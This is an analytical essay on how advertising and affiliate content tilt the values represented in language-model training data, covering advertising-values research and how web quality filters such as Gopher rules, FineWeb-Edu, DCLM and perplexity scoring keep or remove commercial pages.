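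A language model can't learn from an advertisement for headphones whether 2% or 30% of buyers return them. Unpaid owners who write a year later that they still use the headphones every day, or that they wish they had kept their old pair, give much better evidence of whether the purchase was a good one.

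## Which values commercial text overstates and leaves out

An advertisement is a poor guide to whether buyers were glad they bought, but a corpus contains millions of commercial texts, and one might hope that their errors cancel out. Some do. One reviewer overrates the Corvane 3 headphones because he tried them on a good day, another underrates them because her parcel came late, and the average of many such reviews ends up close to what reviewers generally think. Errors that mostly point the same way don't cancel, however many reviews there are. For the average of n independent texts,

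expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

where σ² measures how much individual texts scatter around their own average, and b is the tilt, the distance between that average and the truth. More text shrinks σ²/n but leaves b² as it was.

The same commercial texts can have fairly random errors on one question and a consistent bias on another. When rival headphone makers exaggerate, their claims partly cancel out on the question of which pair is best, but not on whether to buy headphones at all, because they all sell headphones.

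### The size of the tilt

How far commercial text moves the overall picture depends on how much of it there is and how much it differs from the rest:

observed endorsement = (1 − c) × ordinary endorsement + c × commercial endorsement

Here c is the commercial share of the text on a particular question. For questions about purchases, c can be many times the commercial share of the whole corpus. "Endorsement" means the share of texts that speak in favour of something, whether or not anyone would still favour it on reflection.

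Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of ordinary texts about replacing working headphones favour it, 95% of commercial texts do, and c is 0.3. Observed endorsement is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 95%, or 56.5%, so most of the text favours replacing the headphones even though most ordinary writers are against it.

This figure stays at 56.5% however large the corpus gets. With 100 texts, the sampling error is about five percentage points, so a careful learner would be unsure which side has the majority. With a million, the error is about 0.05 points, and the learner would be nearly certain of the wrong answer.

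The tilt equals the commercial share, c, multiplied by the gap between commercial and ordinary endorsement, here 0.3 × 55, or 16.5 points. If c were 0.03, the tilt would be under two points. A learner given both c and the 95% commercial endorsement rate could recover the ordinary rate of 40%. But if it estimated c at 0.2, it would arrive at 47%, so a rough estimate of the commercial share removes only part of the tilt.

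Ordinary text is also an imperfect baseline. People usually post about headphones when they are delighted or furious, and rarely when a pair simply works. The formula therefore measures the tilt relative to what unpaid people write, which may differ from what people value.

### The distorted mirror

Marketing scholars have long argued about whether advertising misrepresents a society's values. Richard Pollay's 1986 paper *The Distorted Mirror* surveyed what North American scholars in the humanities and social sciences had written about advertising's cultural character. Pollay concluded that advertising draws on values a society already has, but selects the ones that advertisers think will sell. His survey collected opinions, so it is better evidence of how many scholars shared this worry than of what advertisements contain.

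Morris Holbrook replied in 1987 that advertising is varied and reflects a society's values more than it shapes them. According to Ripley's *The Creation of a Youth Culture* (1999), Holbrook's complaint was that it is unfair to smash a mirror because we dislike the reflection.

Pollay answered the same year with four reasons why advertising doesn't use all values equally. *Reklamlarda Değerler*, Onay's study of Turkish commercials, sets them out. Some values are easier to attach to existing products, some are easier to show or dramatise, some are more likely to be believed or get a strong response, and advertising professionals have a subculture of their own. For example, a single picture can show youth, but humility is hard to photograph and even harder to connect to a car.

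Some historical evidence supports the point about subculture. *Insights Into Consumer Behavior From Historical Studies of Advertising* (Pollay, 1987) reviews Roland Marchand's study of some 180,000 advertisements, which focused on the 1920s and 1930s. Agencies recruited widely to stay in touch with ordinary people, but the staff of the major agencies became an urban elite anyway. Their advertisements repeatedly told a story in which strangers meet a person for the first time and judge them harshly for some small failing. Pollay suspects that this story partly reflected life in an advertising agency, where clients were always judging the staff.

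Holbrook's reply works better as a defence of advertisers than as a reason to trust advertisements as evidence. Variety among advertisements helps where sellers promote different values, such as tradition and technology, but not where they all want the same thing. Advertising can also misrepresent people's values without changing those values. Similarly, a family photo album records real holidays and doesn't cause them, but someone who knew the family only from the album would overestimate how often they smile.

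It also isn't clear how closely advertising follows local values. Lerman and Callow, in *Content Analysis In Crosscultural Advertising Research*, observe that researchers generally assume it does, "rightly or wrongly". Begu (2008), in *Are U.S. and French Cultural Differences Reflected in Advertising Appeals?*, tested eight expected links between national culture and advertising appeals in American and French magazines, and confirmed three.

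### Counting the values in advertisements

Measuring the distortion requires people to check the text against a list of values. Pollay's 1983 coding method, which later researchers adopted widely, defines 42 appeals. Pollay (1988), in *Keeping Advertising from Going Down in History*, reported a fairly stable ranking of values in American print advertisements from 1900 to 1980 and television advertisements from the 1970s.

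*Advertising and cultural values* (Pollay and Gallagher, 1990) compared advertising's profile of values with the public's, probably using the same data. Advertising's profile was highly consistent over time and between media, but it correlated only weakly with the values of the general population. The correlation was also low for heavy media users, so advertisers weren't simply reflecting the values of the people who saw the most advertisements.

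This is the most direct evidence for a consistent tilt, but a low correlation can also arise because advertisements are about products. A soap maker has good reason to mention that its soap works, while few people would list product effectiveness among their guiding values. Some of the mismatch would therefore appear even if advertisers chose their appeals honestly.

Later studies examined which values appear most often in television commercials. Onay checked each of 400 commercials shown on Turkish national television in 2007 for 25 values, using Pollay and Gallagher's definitions. Zhang and Harwood (2004), in *Modernization and Tradition in an Age of Globalization*, had coders pick the one dominant value in each of 496 commercials recorded in China in 2000. The two coders agreed on 90% of the 240 commercials they both coded.

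| | Onay, Turkey | Zhang and Harwood, China |
|---|---|---|
| Values per commercial | Any number | One |
| Most frequent | Modern (53.3%), youth (48.3%), mildness (45.5%) | Quality or effectiveness (26.4%), family (11.7%), modernity (11.3%) |
| Least frequent | Respect (1.5%), pride (2.5%), maturity and status (5.0% each) | Environmentalism (1.6%), materialism (2.0%), education (2.2%) |

In a third study, *Documenting the changing cultural values in TV advertising in Ireland*, O'Driscoll (2021) coded 214 Irish commercials from the 1960s to the 1980s. Enjoyment and leisure came first, then success and status, then modernity and technology.

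Modernity is among the top three values in all three countries. That fits a bias towards buying, because praising new products gives people a reason to replace what they have. The other values rank much less consistently. Success and status came second in Ireland but appeared in only about 5% of the Chinese commercials, and status alone was as rare in the Turkish ones.

Much of this variation may come from the products advertised. Youth appeared in 81% of the personal-care commercials in Onay's study, but in only 11% of those for retailers. Chan's *Cultural values in Hong Kong's print advertising, 1946-96* analysed 580 advertisements and found that product type explained more of the variation in values than date did. A web corpus presumably has a different mix of products from evening television, so its ranking of values could be quite different.

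Onay reads his results as support for the view that advertising reflects existing values, since modernity, youth and mildness are values of the Turkish upper-middle class, which advertisers usually target. But advertisers still select whose values to reflect, so a learner who took the commercials as evidence about Turkey would learn mostly about its wealthier consumers.

In all these studies, people coded television or print advertisements, so applying the findings to product pages and affiliate reviews is an extrapolation. Software could now do the coding on a much larger scale. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that automatically extracts statements of value from texts and assesses whether a text agrees or conflicts with a given value. Comparing its results on a corpus's product pages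 and personal blogs would give real figures for the mixture formula.

### Other values as reasons to buy

Only 2% of the Chinese commercials had materialism as their dominant value, while nearly 12% had family. These figures make advertising look less materialistic than it is, because Zhang and Harwood's coding definitions put appeals to buy products under other values. They counted a commercial under "family" if it presented the product as good for the family, under "filial piety" if it suggested that viewers should buy the product for their elders to show love and respect, and under "environmentalism" if it suggested that buying the product showed concern for the environment.

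Advertisers may mention love of one's parents about as often as other people do and still misrepresent it by implying that it calls for a purchase. In the headphones article, this might take the form of "treat Dad to better sound". A learner that only counted how often each value appeared would miss this distortion, because it lies in what the value supposedly requires.

### What commercial text leaves out

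Commercial text most obviously leaves out reasons not to buy. A publisher paid on commission has little reason to mention that a repair costs £10, that the price usually falls in November or that most people can't hear the difference. It is also likely to leave out comparisons with products that pay no commission and with buying nothing.

Commercial text also tends to leave out contentment with what one already has, though sellers have sometimes argued against it openly. In the period Marchand studied, companies began selling products from cameras to cellar boilers in coordinated colours, and Pollay describes how this challenged the older values of permanence and practicality. The trade coined the phrases "progressive obsolescence" and "creative waste".

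Good things that nobody sells, such as an afternoon with a friend or a good night's sleep, appear in advertisements mostly as background for a product. Attachments to particular things are harder to use, even as background. *Advertising as Capitalist Realism* points out that national advertising keeps places and times vague, and describes a 1980 Volkswagen advertisement shot in front of the US Capitol. The advertiser airbrushed out a statue of Ulysses S. Grant because the small part visible above the car looked confusing. A company selling to millions of people can't appeal to one woman's fondness for her father's old radio, which also gives her a reason not to replace it.

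### Why omissions are hard to detect

If a product page claims a battery life of 40 hours and owners report 18, the claims conflict, and a model can use other cues to judge which is more reliable. If the page omits battery life, it makes no claim for the owners' reports to contradict. Training adds up prediction errors only over words in the corpus, so the missing sentence contributes nothing to the total.

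A language model learns something from what is missing in its training text, because it gives a low probability to sentences that rarely appear there. If headphone reviews almost never recommend keeping the old pair, the model will rarely predict that recommendation in a review. But the recommendation could be rare because it is wrong, because it is too obvious to write down, or because nobody could earn money by writing it, and its rarity alone doesn't show which.

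An omission is weak evidence when the writer was unlikely to mention the subject anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that a learner starts with a 50% estimate that most owners of last year's headphones are content with them. Paid articles recommend keeping the old pair 2% of the time if most owners are content and 1% of the time if they aren't. After ten paid articles that don't recommend it, the learner should lower its estimate only to about 47%. But if it mistakes them for forum posts, which would recommend keeping the old pair 60% of the time if most owners were content and 10% of the time if they weren't, its estimate falls to about 0.03%.

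Human researchers can miss omissions for a similar reason. Zhang and Harwood's team watched a sample of commercials and listed the values they saw until they considered the list exhaustive, which gave them 13. This is a sensible way to describe what advertisements contain, but a value that no advertiser used couldn't get onto the list, so the results have no entry showing contentment at 0%.

However, omission alone can only dilute a value. If 20% of ordinary texts on a subject express contentment, no commercial texts do, and commercial texts are a share c of the total, then (1 − c) × 20% of all texts on the subject express it, or 14% when c is 0.3. The value nearly disappears only where almost all text on the subject is commercial, as may be true of obscure products that few people discuss for pleasure.

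### When sales text and engagement bait pull apart

Sales text encourages buying, while engagement bait emphasises whatever gets attention, often alarm, conflict or curiosity. For example, a tearful article about a woman who puts on her late father's headphones may even celebrate keeping an old pair instead of buying a new one.

Commercials and headlines also differ in mood. Mildness appeared in 45.5% of the commercials Onay studied and wildness in 13.3%, and he suggests that advertisers preferred mild characters to avoid offending viewers. In the Upworthy tests, gloomier headlines got more clicks.

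The biases of sales texts and engagement bait can therefore cancel out across the whole corpus even if they don't cancel out on any single subject. Suppose that 60% of ordinary texts that mention strangers present them as trustworthy, compared with 90% of sales texts and 20% of engagement bait. These figures and the shares below are invented.

| Text | Sales share | Bait share | Strangers presented as trustworthy |
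|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 10% | 10% | 59% |
| Pages about holidays | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Pages about crime | 2% | 30% | 49% |

The corpus as a whole is only one point away from ordinary text, but its pages about holidays express too much trust and its pages about crime too much suspicion. A model that predicts text based on subject would learn both errors.

Sellers, too, use alarm when they have a cure to offer. According to Pollay's review, Listerine's makers marketed it as an aftershave and a dandruff treatment, among other things, but had the most success selling it as a cure for bad breath. During the Depression, advertisers warned parents that skinny children faced social humiliation.

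Where the tilts do oppose each other, removing only one can increase the overall distortion. If a developer deleted all the sales text from the corpus in the table but kept the engagement bait, the share of texts presenting strangers as trustworthy would fall from 59% to about 56%, further from the 60% in ordinary text.

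## What general quality filters remove and what they let through

Removing only some commercial text can make a corpus more distorted, so it matters which pages developers discard. They discard most of what Common Crawl collects, usually to improve quality. In corpus building, a "quality" page is one that is fluent, looks like ordinary prose or helps a model do well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A page written to earn a commission can meet all of these criteria.

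Three invented pages illustrate the effects of filtering. The first is keyword spam, with lines such as "best headphones cheap headphones buy best cheap headphones online". The second is a shop's product page for the Corvane 3. The third is a polished affiliate review, "The Best Headphones of 2026", in a well-known magazine.

### What developers mean by quality

Many filters judge quality by how closely a page resembles text that developers already trust. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. GPT-3's developers compared web pages with Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Meta's filter for LLaMA selected pages similar to those that Wikipedia cites. None of these comparisons penalises a page because its author earns a commission, and Reddit users can link to a good product review as easily as to a news report.

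Wettig and colleagues examined two newer classifiers. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model rated the educational value of sample pages, and developers trained a small model to imitate the ratings. The DCLM classifier gives higher scores to pages with words and word pairs typical of a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. An affiliate review that explains how noise cancellation works could score well with either classifier.

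Developers also judge a dataset by how well models trained on it score on benchmarks, so what counts as quality depends on the benchmark. Wettig's team trained 512 small models on different mixtures of web pages and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of an everyday description. Fashion and beauty pages made up 2.4% of the original corpus. The predicted best mixture for MMLU contained almost none, while the one for HellaSwag contained 4.8%.

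The mixture for both benchmarks raised listicles from 3.1% to 5.7% and cut user reviews from 1.9% to almost nothing. The predictions are sensitive to noise, so the exact figures matter little. But by this standard, an article listing the ten best headphones could count as better data than an owner's review of a pair they bought.

### How a page loses the signs of who paid

Many pipelines start by blocking certain addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus built with a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in a page's address, both meant to catch fraud, pornography, violence and gambling. The keyword-spam page might be blocked if its site is known for fraud, but there is no reason for the list to include the shop or the magazine. Penedo's team also found that commonly used blocklists wrongly include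 popular blogging platforms. A poorly checked blocklist could therefore remove posts by hobbyists who write about headphones for free, while keeping the magazine.

Next, software extracts the text. Penedo and colleagues found that Common Crawl's plain-text version contained too many menus, advertisements and other irrelevant lines, so they started from each page's original code. They used a program called trafilatura to pick out the main text and skip menus, headers, footers and advertisements, then deleted every web address.

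This cleaning removes the clearest mark of an affiliate page, the tagged link behind the "check price" button. Wettig's team had the same problem when labelling pages by format, and noted in their instructions that links aren't visible in the text and have to be deduced. The page's own URL is also useful evidence, since without it their classifier's agreement with the large model that had labelled its training pages fell from 91.8% to 88.9%.

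Quality filters miss affiliate pages partly because text extraction discards the links before the filters run. A developer who starts from the original HTML, as Penedo's team did, could look for affiliate links before extracting the text. After extraction, the developer would have to retrieve the page from the archive again.

Most banner advertisements, by contrast, are missing before text extraction begins. Websites usually sell this space automatically, using code that fetches the advertisement after the page has started to load in a reader's browser. Common Crawl saves the page without running that code. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found only empty placeholders where such advertisements would have appeared. The commercial text in a corpus is therefore mostly what publishers and shops put on the page themselves,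 including affiliate reviews and sponsored articles.

Whether a "sponsored" label survives text extraction depends on where the publisher puts it. Extraction is likely to drop a label in the site's header and will certainly drop one that exists only as an image. A sentence like "Corvane paid for this article" in the opening paragraph should survive, at least at this stage. A developer could measure the losses by searching the original pages for such labels and checking how many remain in the cleaned text.

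### Rules about the surface of a page

Surface rules filter pages by countable features such as length and punctuation. Two widely copied sets come from C4, a web corpus published by Google researchers, and Gopher, a DeepMind language model from 2021. The Gopher rules, 19 of them in Lucy's reproduction, remove pages with unusual lengths, too many symbols, too much repetition or too few common English words.

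The keyword-spam page fails easily. Three of the nine words in its sample line are "headphones", and the line has none of the common words, such as "the" and "of", that ordinary English needs. Penedo and colleagues adopted the Gopher rules largely to remove machine-generated spam such as keyword lists, boilerplate and strings of symbols. The rules would be much less effective against a content-farm article that discusses headphones in complete sentences.

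Rules like C4's can have an odd effect on the product page, because they keep only lines that end with suitable punctuation. Suppose the page contains these lines:

- Weight: 250 g
- Battery life: 40 hours
- You deserve headphones that keep up with you.

The rule deletes the weight and the battery life but keeps the slogan. If the page has enough full sentences left to stay in the corpus, the cleaned version has fewer facts and a larger share of sales talk than the original.

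Penedo's team added a rule that deletes lines such as calls to action, navigation buttons and counts of social media likes. If these lines make up more than 5% of a page, the rule removes the whole page. It would remove a 150-word product page with 12 words of buttons, because the buttons are 8% of the text. An affiliate review of 1,600 words with ten "check price" buttons would lose 20 words, or about 1%, and stay in the corpus without the buttons, which are one sign of its commercial purpose.

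Lucy and colleagues measured whose websites the Gopher rules remove. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from crawls made between 2020 and 2023, and grouped them into 50 topics by the words on those pages. They then ran one other page from each site through the filters.

| Topic of the "about" page | Removed by the Gopher rules |
|---|---|
| Fashion, women | 47% |
| Furniture, jewelry | 42% |
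| Online, store | 40% |
| Solutions, technology | 20% |
| Financial, clients | 20% |
| Insurance, care | 20% |
| Law, legal | 19% |

The rules seem to remove sellers' pages that have few words and keep those written in paragraphs. Three groups dominated by things for sale lose at least 40% of their pages, while insurers and financial advisers, who also want customers, lose only half that share. When the researchers read some pages from heavily filtered groups, they found lists of product names and specifications, often from pages that had probably relied on pictures.

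The results for individuals fit this explanation. The rules removed 42% of pages from people who described themselves as jewellery designers but only 17% from executive coaches. A coach's website may be just as promotional, but a coach has to explain the service in prose because there is no physical product to photograph.

These figures predate FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and they cover websites with an "about" page, which may be better organised than most. Newer audits by Wettig's team and by Idahl and colleagues classify pages by format or content rather than by creator, so they can't update these figures.

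### Removing copies can also remove disclosures

Penedo and colleagues looked for duplicates in two ways. They first searched for near copies of whole documents, which they found very effective at catching placeholder SEO text repeated across websites. This step would probably remove many copied product descriptions, and the keyword-spam page if the earlier rules had missed it, but not the affiliate review.

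They then searched otherwise different documents for identical passages and deleted any match longer than 50 tokens, giving disclaimers and notices as examples of what this removes. Affiliate disclosures are also notices, and magazines often print the same one on every review. If the disclosure is 45 words long, or about 60 tokens, this step can delete it and leave the review's praise in place. A disclosure as short as "(Aff link)" falls below the threshold, so this step doesn't delete it.

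If a site copies a full explanation word for word, that explanation is therefore more likely to be removed than a short label. Full explanations were the ones that helped readers most in the experiment by Mathur and colleagues.

How often this happens depends on the size of the site. To limit computation, Penedo's team split the archive into 100 parts and looked for copies only within each part. If pages are assigned to parts at random, each copy of a disclosure on a site with 300 reviews has about a 95% chance of being in the same part as another copy, compared with about 17% on a site with 20 reviews. Large affiliate publishers are therefore the most likely to lose their disclosures, unless they vary the wording.

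### Perplexity and the advantage of fluent writing

Another kind of filter uses a small language model to measure how predictable a page is. In the version Lucy and colleagues tested, the model had learned from Wikipedia and predicted each word from the four before it. A page's score is its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i. A typical probability (the geometric mean) of 1/200 gives a perplexity of 200, and one of 1/5,000 gives a perplexity of 5,000. Developers keep the pages with low perplexity, in some cases only the lowest third.

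Keyword spam has high perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, which contains almost no sentences like it. A product page full of model numbers may also score badly. An affiliate review of headphones scores better because a professional wrote it in normal sentences and an editor corrected them. The score would be about the same if the writer had never used the headphones.

Idahl and colleagues point out that this method gives good scores to fluent nonsense and bad scores to valuable but unconventional text, including conversation. This disadvantages unpaid writers. A forum member who types "had mine 2 yrs, left ear died, still wouldnt swap em" gives better evidence about headphone owners than the magazine does, but the sentence doesn't resemble Wikipedia's prose.

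Lucy's team also found that perplexity ranks topics much as an English-language detector does, with a correlation of 0.86, so topics whose pages look less like standard English get worse perplexity scores on average. Perplexity is useful for finding broken text but has very little to do with whether the author was sincere.

### Why discarding most pages may not change the mixture

These pipelines discard a lot of text. RefinedWeb kept 48% of Common Crawl's documents after blocking addresses, extracting text and selecting English. Most of the documents removed weren't in English. Surface rules reduced the share to 23%, and removing duplicates reduced it to about 12%. The percentages are approximate because the researchers counted documents in the early stages and tokens in the later ones.

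The stages improved test scores, as their designers intended. A model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) averaged 52.7% on six tests when trained on the text before the surface rules were applied, 54.3% with those rules, and 56.2% with duplicates removed as well. These scores don't show whether the commercial share of the text rose or fell.

Graf's team replaced the comments on web pages with text designed to influence a model, then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. Surface rules kept 28.8% of the pages, an English filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together, these rates imply that about 5.5% of pages survived. With the original comments, 7.2% survived, and the team concluded that the replacement made no significant difference to filtering.

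That is some evidence that ordinary filters depend very little on why somebody wrote a text. However, it comes from a single pipeline, and the filters were applied to whole pages, of which the comments may have been only a small part. It also doesn't measure how often sales pages pass the filters.

The commercial share after filtering depends on how often commercial pages survive compared with other pages:

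odds after = odds before × (survival rate of commercial pages ÷ survival rate of other pages)

Filtering changes the commercial share of a corpus only if it removes commercial pages at a different rate from other pages. If 5% of pages are affiliate reviews and a pipeline discards 90% of both the reviews and the other pages, reviews still make up 5% of what is left. If it discards 80% of the reviews and 90% of the other pages, their share rises to 9.5%.

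Affiliate reviews could have an advantage in the Dolma 3 pipeline because the score a page needs depends on its topic. A headphones review only has to beat a cut-off for pages on similar subjects, and doesn't compete directly with physics lectures. If many of the other pages on those subjects are bare product listings or careless forum posts, a professionally edited review should do well.

### What FineWeb-Edu and DCLM keep

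Wettig and colleagues report how much of each format survives filtering, which the other studies do not. They used each classifier to select the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens from their 200-billion-token corpus and compared each format's share. All figures in the table are percentages of tokens.

| Format | Before | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Spam / Ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
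| Listicle | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| News (Org.) | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| User Review | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |

Both classifiers remove much of the openly commercial text. Product pages and spam together fall from 13.7% to 4.6% with FineWeb-Edu and 4.2% with DCLM. When listicles and news from organisations are included, the total falls from 20.2% to 10.0% and 7.9% respectively. The share of sales text in a modern filtered corpus is therefore likely to be half that of the raw web or less.

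Listicles, the format most likely to contain "best headphones" articles, make up about the same share of the corpus after filtering. Each classifier keeps 15% of all tokens. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 14% of listicle tokens and DCLM keeps 15%, compared with about 5% and 4% of product-page tokens. Listicles therefore grow from 15% of the text in the four most commercial formats to 28% after FineWeb-Edu and 39% after DCLM. Many listicles sell nothing, so these percentages don't measure the share of affiliate reviews. But the remaining commercial text has shifted from pages that plainly sell something towards articles that offer advice.

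The decline in user reviews relative to listicles is more worrying. Before filtering, the corpus has about 1.6 tokens of listicles for every token of user reviews. After DCLM filtering it has 2.6, and after FineWeb-Edu about 14, although rounding makes that last figure imprecise. Some user reviews are fake, as the market for five-star Amazon reviews shows, but many come from people who bought the product with their own money, and few of those people write the educational prose that FineWeb-Edu selects for.

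DCLM makes up for this loss, since its selection contains more comments and personal blogs than the original corpus. The classifiers can be roughly compared by the share of product pages and listicles in a group made up of those two formats, user reviews, comment sections, question-and-answer forums and personal blogs. That share is 30% before filtering, 24% after FineWeb-Edu and 12% after DCLM. By this measure, DCLM greatly improves the balance between sellers and ordinary writers, while FineWeb-Edu improves it only slightly. The balance in text about any particular purchase could be quite different, because most blogs and comments aren't about shopping.

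The classifiers also change which subjects the corpus covers. FineWeb-Edu cuts fashion and beauty from 2.4% to 0.3%, and computer hardware and electronics from 2.1% to 1.0%, so its selection has a smaller share of text about headphones, including paid praise. But health more than doubles, from 6.5% to 14.3%. Buyers can't judge many health products even after using them, and a vitamin company's article on how the body absorbs magnesium can look much like a lesson. It is an open question how much of the added health text comes from sellers, but that seems more important than how much headphone advertising got through.

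A category's share can also stay stable while the pages that survive within it change. Wettig's team tested this by copying each classifier's mixture of topics and formats but choosing pages at random within each category. The copied mixture gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's improvement in average benchmark scores but only 35% of DCLM's, so much of DCLM's benefit seems to come from choosing particular pages within a category. The listicles that DCLM keeps may therefore be quite unlike the ones it discards. They might contain more careful testing, or they might simply resemble a chatbot's answers.

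The second possibility matters because publishers can now use chatbots to write articles. A classifier that scores text on its resemblance to GPT-4's conversations may give high scores to affiliate reviews that a similar model wrote. Researchers could test this directly by having a model rewrite a few thousand human reviews without changing the recommendations, then comparing the scores of the two versions.

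### Heavily commercial pages in the highest tier

Nvidia researchers built the Nemotron-CC corpus from Common Crawl and combined several classifiers to sort its documents into five quality tiers. Idahl and colleagues rated 10,000 documents from each tier on their own scales, including one for commercial bias.

Documents in higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average. But even the "high" tier contained documents whose commercial bias was "heavy" or "pure marketing", as well as some with thin or incomplete content. A company's guide to choosing a mattress can be clear, well organised and informative while recommending only the company's own mattresses. A single quality score combines these features, so the good writing can outweigh the bias.

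The surface rules may not stop such a page either. Idahl and colleagues cite a finding from Nemotron-CC that standard surface rules remove 18% of high-quality tokens, and that models do better if developers exempt high-scoring documents from the rules. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep good writing, but it also lets a polished sales article with a high enough score avoid rules that might have removed it.

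The audit charts the share of heavily commercial documents in each tier but gives no exact percentages in its text. With 10,000 documents per tier, sampling error would be small. If the true rate were 3%, for example, the standard error would be under 0.2 percentage points. Idahl's team has also released ratings for about 156 million documents from Nemotron-CC's high-quality part, so anyone can count the heavily commercial ones there. Each percentage point would represent about 1.6 million documents.

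Errors in the ratings are a bigger concern than sampling. Idahl and colleagues checked the ratings against Gemini-3-Pro's, not human readers', and their largest model had an overall agreement score of 0.779, where 1 would be perfect. They acknowledge that their model and Gemini could make the same mistakes, because theirs learned from annotations by other large commercial models. If all of these models mistake enthusiasm for advertising, the audit will count sincere fans' writing as marketing.

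Mistakes in the other direction may be harder to find. If an affiliate review gets a "minimal" rating because it mentions a few harmless drawbacks, people checking the rating from the text alone would probably agree with it, so a proper check would also need the original page with its links.

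## Filters aimed at advertising, rewriting, and the cost of removal

Nobody designed the general quality filters to find advertising, so a well-written sales article can pass them. A few developers have built filters specifically for advertising. Others rewrite weak pages, or train models on one kind of text at a time to see which kinds help.

### Early advertising classifiers

In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe the corpus behind a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters. They first deleted every document that keywords identified as an advertisement, then trained a classifier to find the remaining spam. Its bad examples were 10,000 junk documents hand-picked from Common Crawl, and its good examples came from a high-quality Chinese corpus. This teaches the classifier to tell junk from good writing rather than paid text from unpaid text, and a fluent affiliate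 review probably looks more like the good examples.

The classifier in *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) sorted Chinese articles into high quality, low quality and advertisements. It removed about two terabytes of text, half of it as advertisements, and left about five, so it labeled at most a seventh of the text as advertising.

Wu's team also checked whether they were discarding good text. Different reviewers read two sets of samples from the rejected advertisements and rated 1.59% and 1.62% of them as high quality. The team considered this low enough to discard all the advertisements. But 1.6% of a terabyte is about 16 gigabytes, which is more than the 10.5 gigabytes of encyclopedia text in the finished corpus. The check also covered only rejected text, so it can't show how many advertisements the classifier missed.

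For English, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained the advertising classifier in *WanJuan-CC* on pages that people had labeled as advertisements or not, following a detailed guide. This should work better than training on hand-picked junk, because annotators also have to decide about borderline pages. A second classifier judged fluency. Together they removed about half of the text left after the earlier steps, but Jin's team gives no separate figure for advertising.

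### Pairing a model of good text with a model of bad text

In *Rethinking KenLM*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024) argue that a perplexity filter trained only on good text misses advertisements because people usually write them politely. They add a second small model trained on bad text and compare how well each model predicts a page.

Their good model learned from 600,000 samples of academic papers and textbook-style writing. The bad one learned from a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages. For each page, they calculate

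score = 0.7 × z_good − 0.3 × z_bad

where z is the page's perplexity under one of the models, minus the average for all pages and divided by the standard deviation. A negative z means that the page is more predictable than average. The filter keeps the pages with the lowest scores, so the minus sign penalises a page that the bad model predicts well. These figures are invented:

| Page | z_good | z_bad | Score |
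|---|---|---|---|
| Physics lecture | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| Polished affiliate review of headphones | −0.5 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Advertisement for an online casino | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.25 |
| Forum post by a headphone owner | 1.0 | −1.5 | 1.15 |

The good model alone can't separate the first three pages. With the bad model added, the casino advertisement scores much worse than the lecture. Kim's team includes an advertisement for online roulette among their examples of what the pairing catches. The affiliate review still scores well because it doesn't read like spam or a tweet.

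The forum post does worst, and this may be a real problem with the method. Kim and colleagues' other example is a chatty personal story, which they consider generally unsuitable for training. The bad model also worked slightly better when trained on tweets alone than on spam alone. A filter of this kind may therefore remove the work of many of the unpaid writers whose opinions give the best evidence of what people value.

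Adding the bad model raised average recall from 81.27% to 89.19%. Recall here is the share of pages with high educational scores that the filter kept, averaged over two settings in which it kept 30% and 60% of all pages. Random selection would average 45%. The two models together are clearly good at finding educational pages and very cheap, at $2.50 for 211 million documents, but this kind of recall doesn't measure the share of advertisements caught and is little evidence of how the filter handles advertising. Kim's team also didn't train a language model on the filtered text.

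### Filtering line by line

A useful page may contain a single line of sales talk, and a filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard both. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, worked on individual lines instead. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents in FineWeb, a large English corpus already cleaned with standard rules. The model invented its own labels for low-quality lines, and the researchers then grouped those labels into eight categories.

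"Promotional & Spam Content" accounted for 2.23% of lines, far below the 11.5% of tokens that Wettig's team found on product pages. The two corpora differ, but another possible reason is that many lines on a sales page look fine on their own.

Henriksson's team then trained a classifier to score how clean a line is, and published examples of the highest- and lowest-scoring lines. One of the highest-scoring begins "I loved the way this shirt looked", which could come from a happy customer or a sponsored blogger. Another, "We aim to make the ceremony an enjoyable celebration", sounds like a business describing its services. The lowest-scoring lines included a press-release header and a bank's legal notice. A line filter can therefore delete the header that identifies a press release but keep the company's praise of itself.

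To test the filter, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on the original text and on versions with 8% and 25% of it removed. With either filtered version, the models needed about a third fewer training steps to reach the best HellaSwag score achieved with the original text. But the filter removed every kind of low-quality line, including formatting errors and citations, so removing promotional lines may have contributed little to this gain.

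### Selecting by commercial bias

A developer can also filter by Idahl and colleagues' commercial bias ratings, alone or combined with their other ratings, for example to keep only documents with a lot of reasoning and little commercial bias.

The computation is manageable for a large laboratory. The team's largest annotation model processes about 27 documents a second on one Nvidia H100 processor. At that rate, the 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web would take about 243,000 processor-hours, or ten days on a thousand processors.

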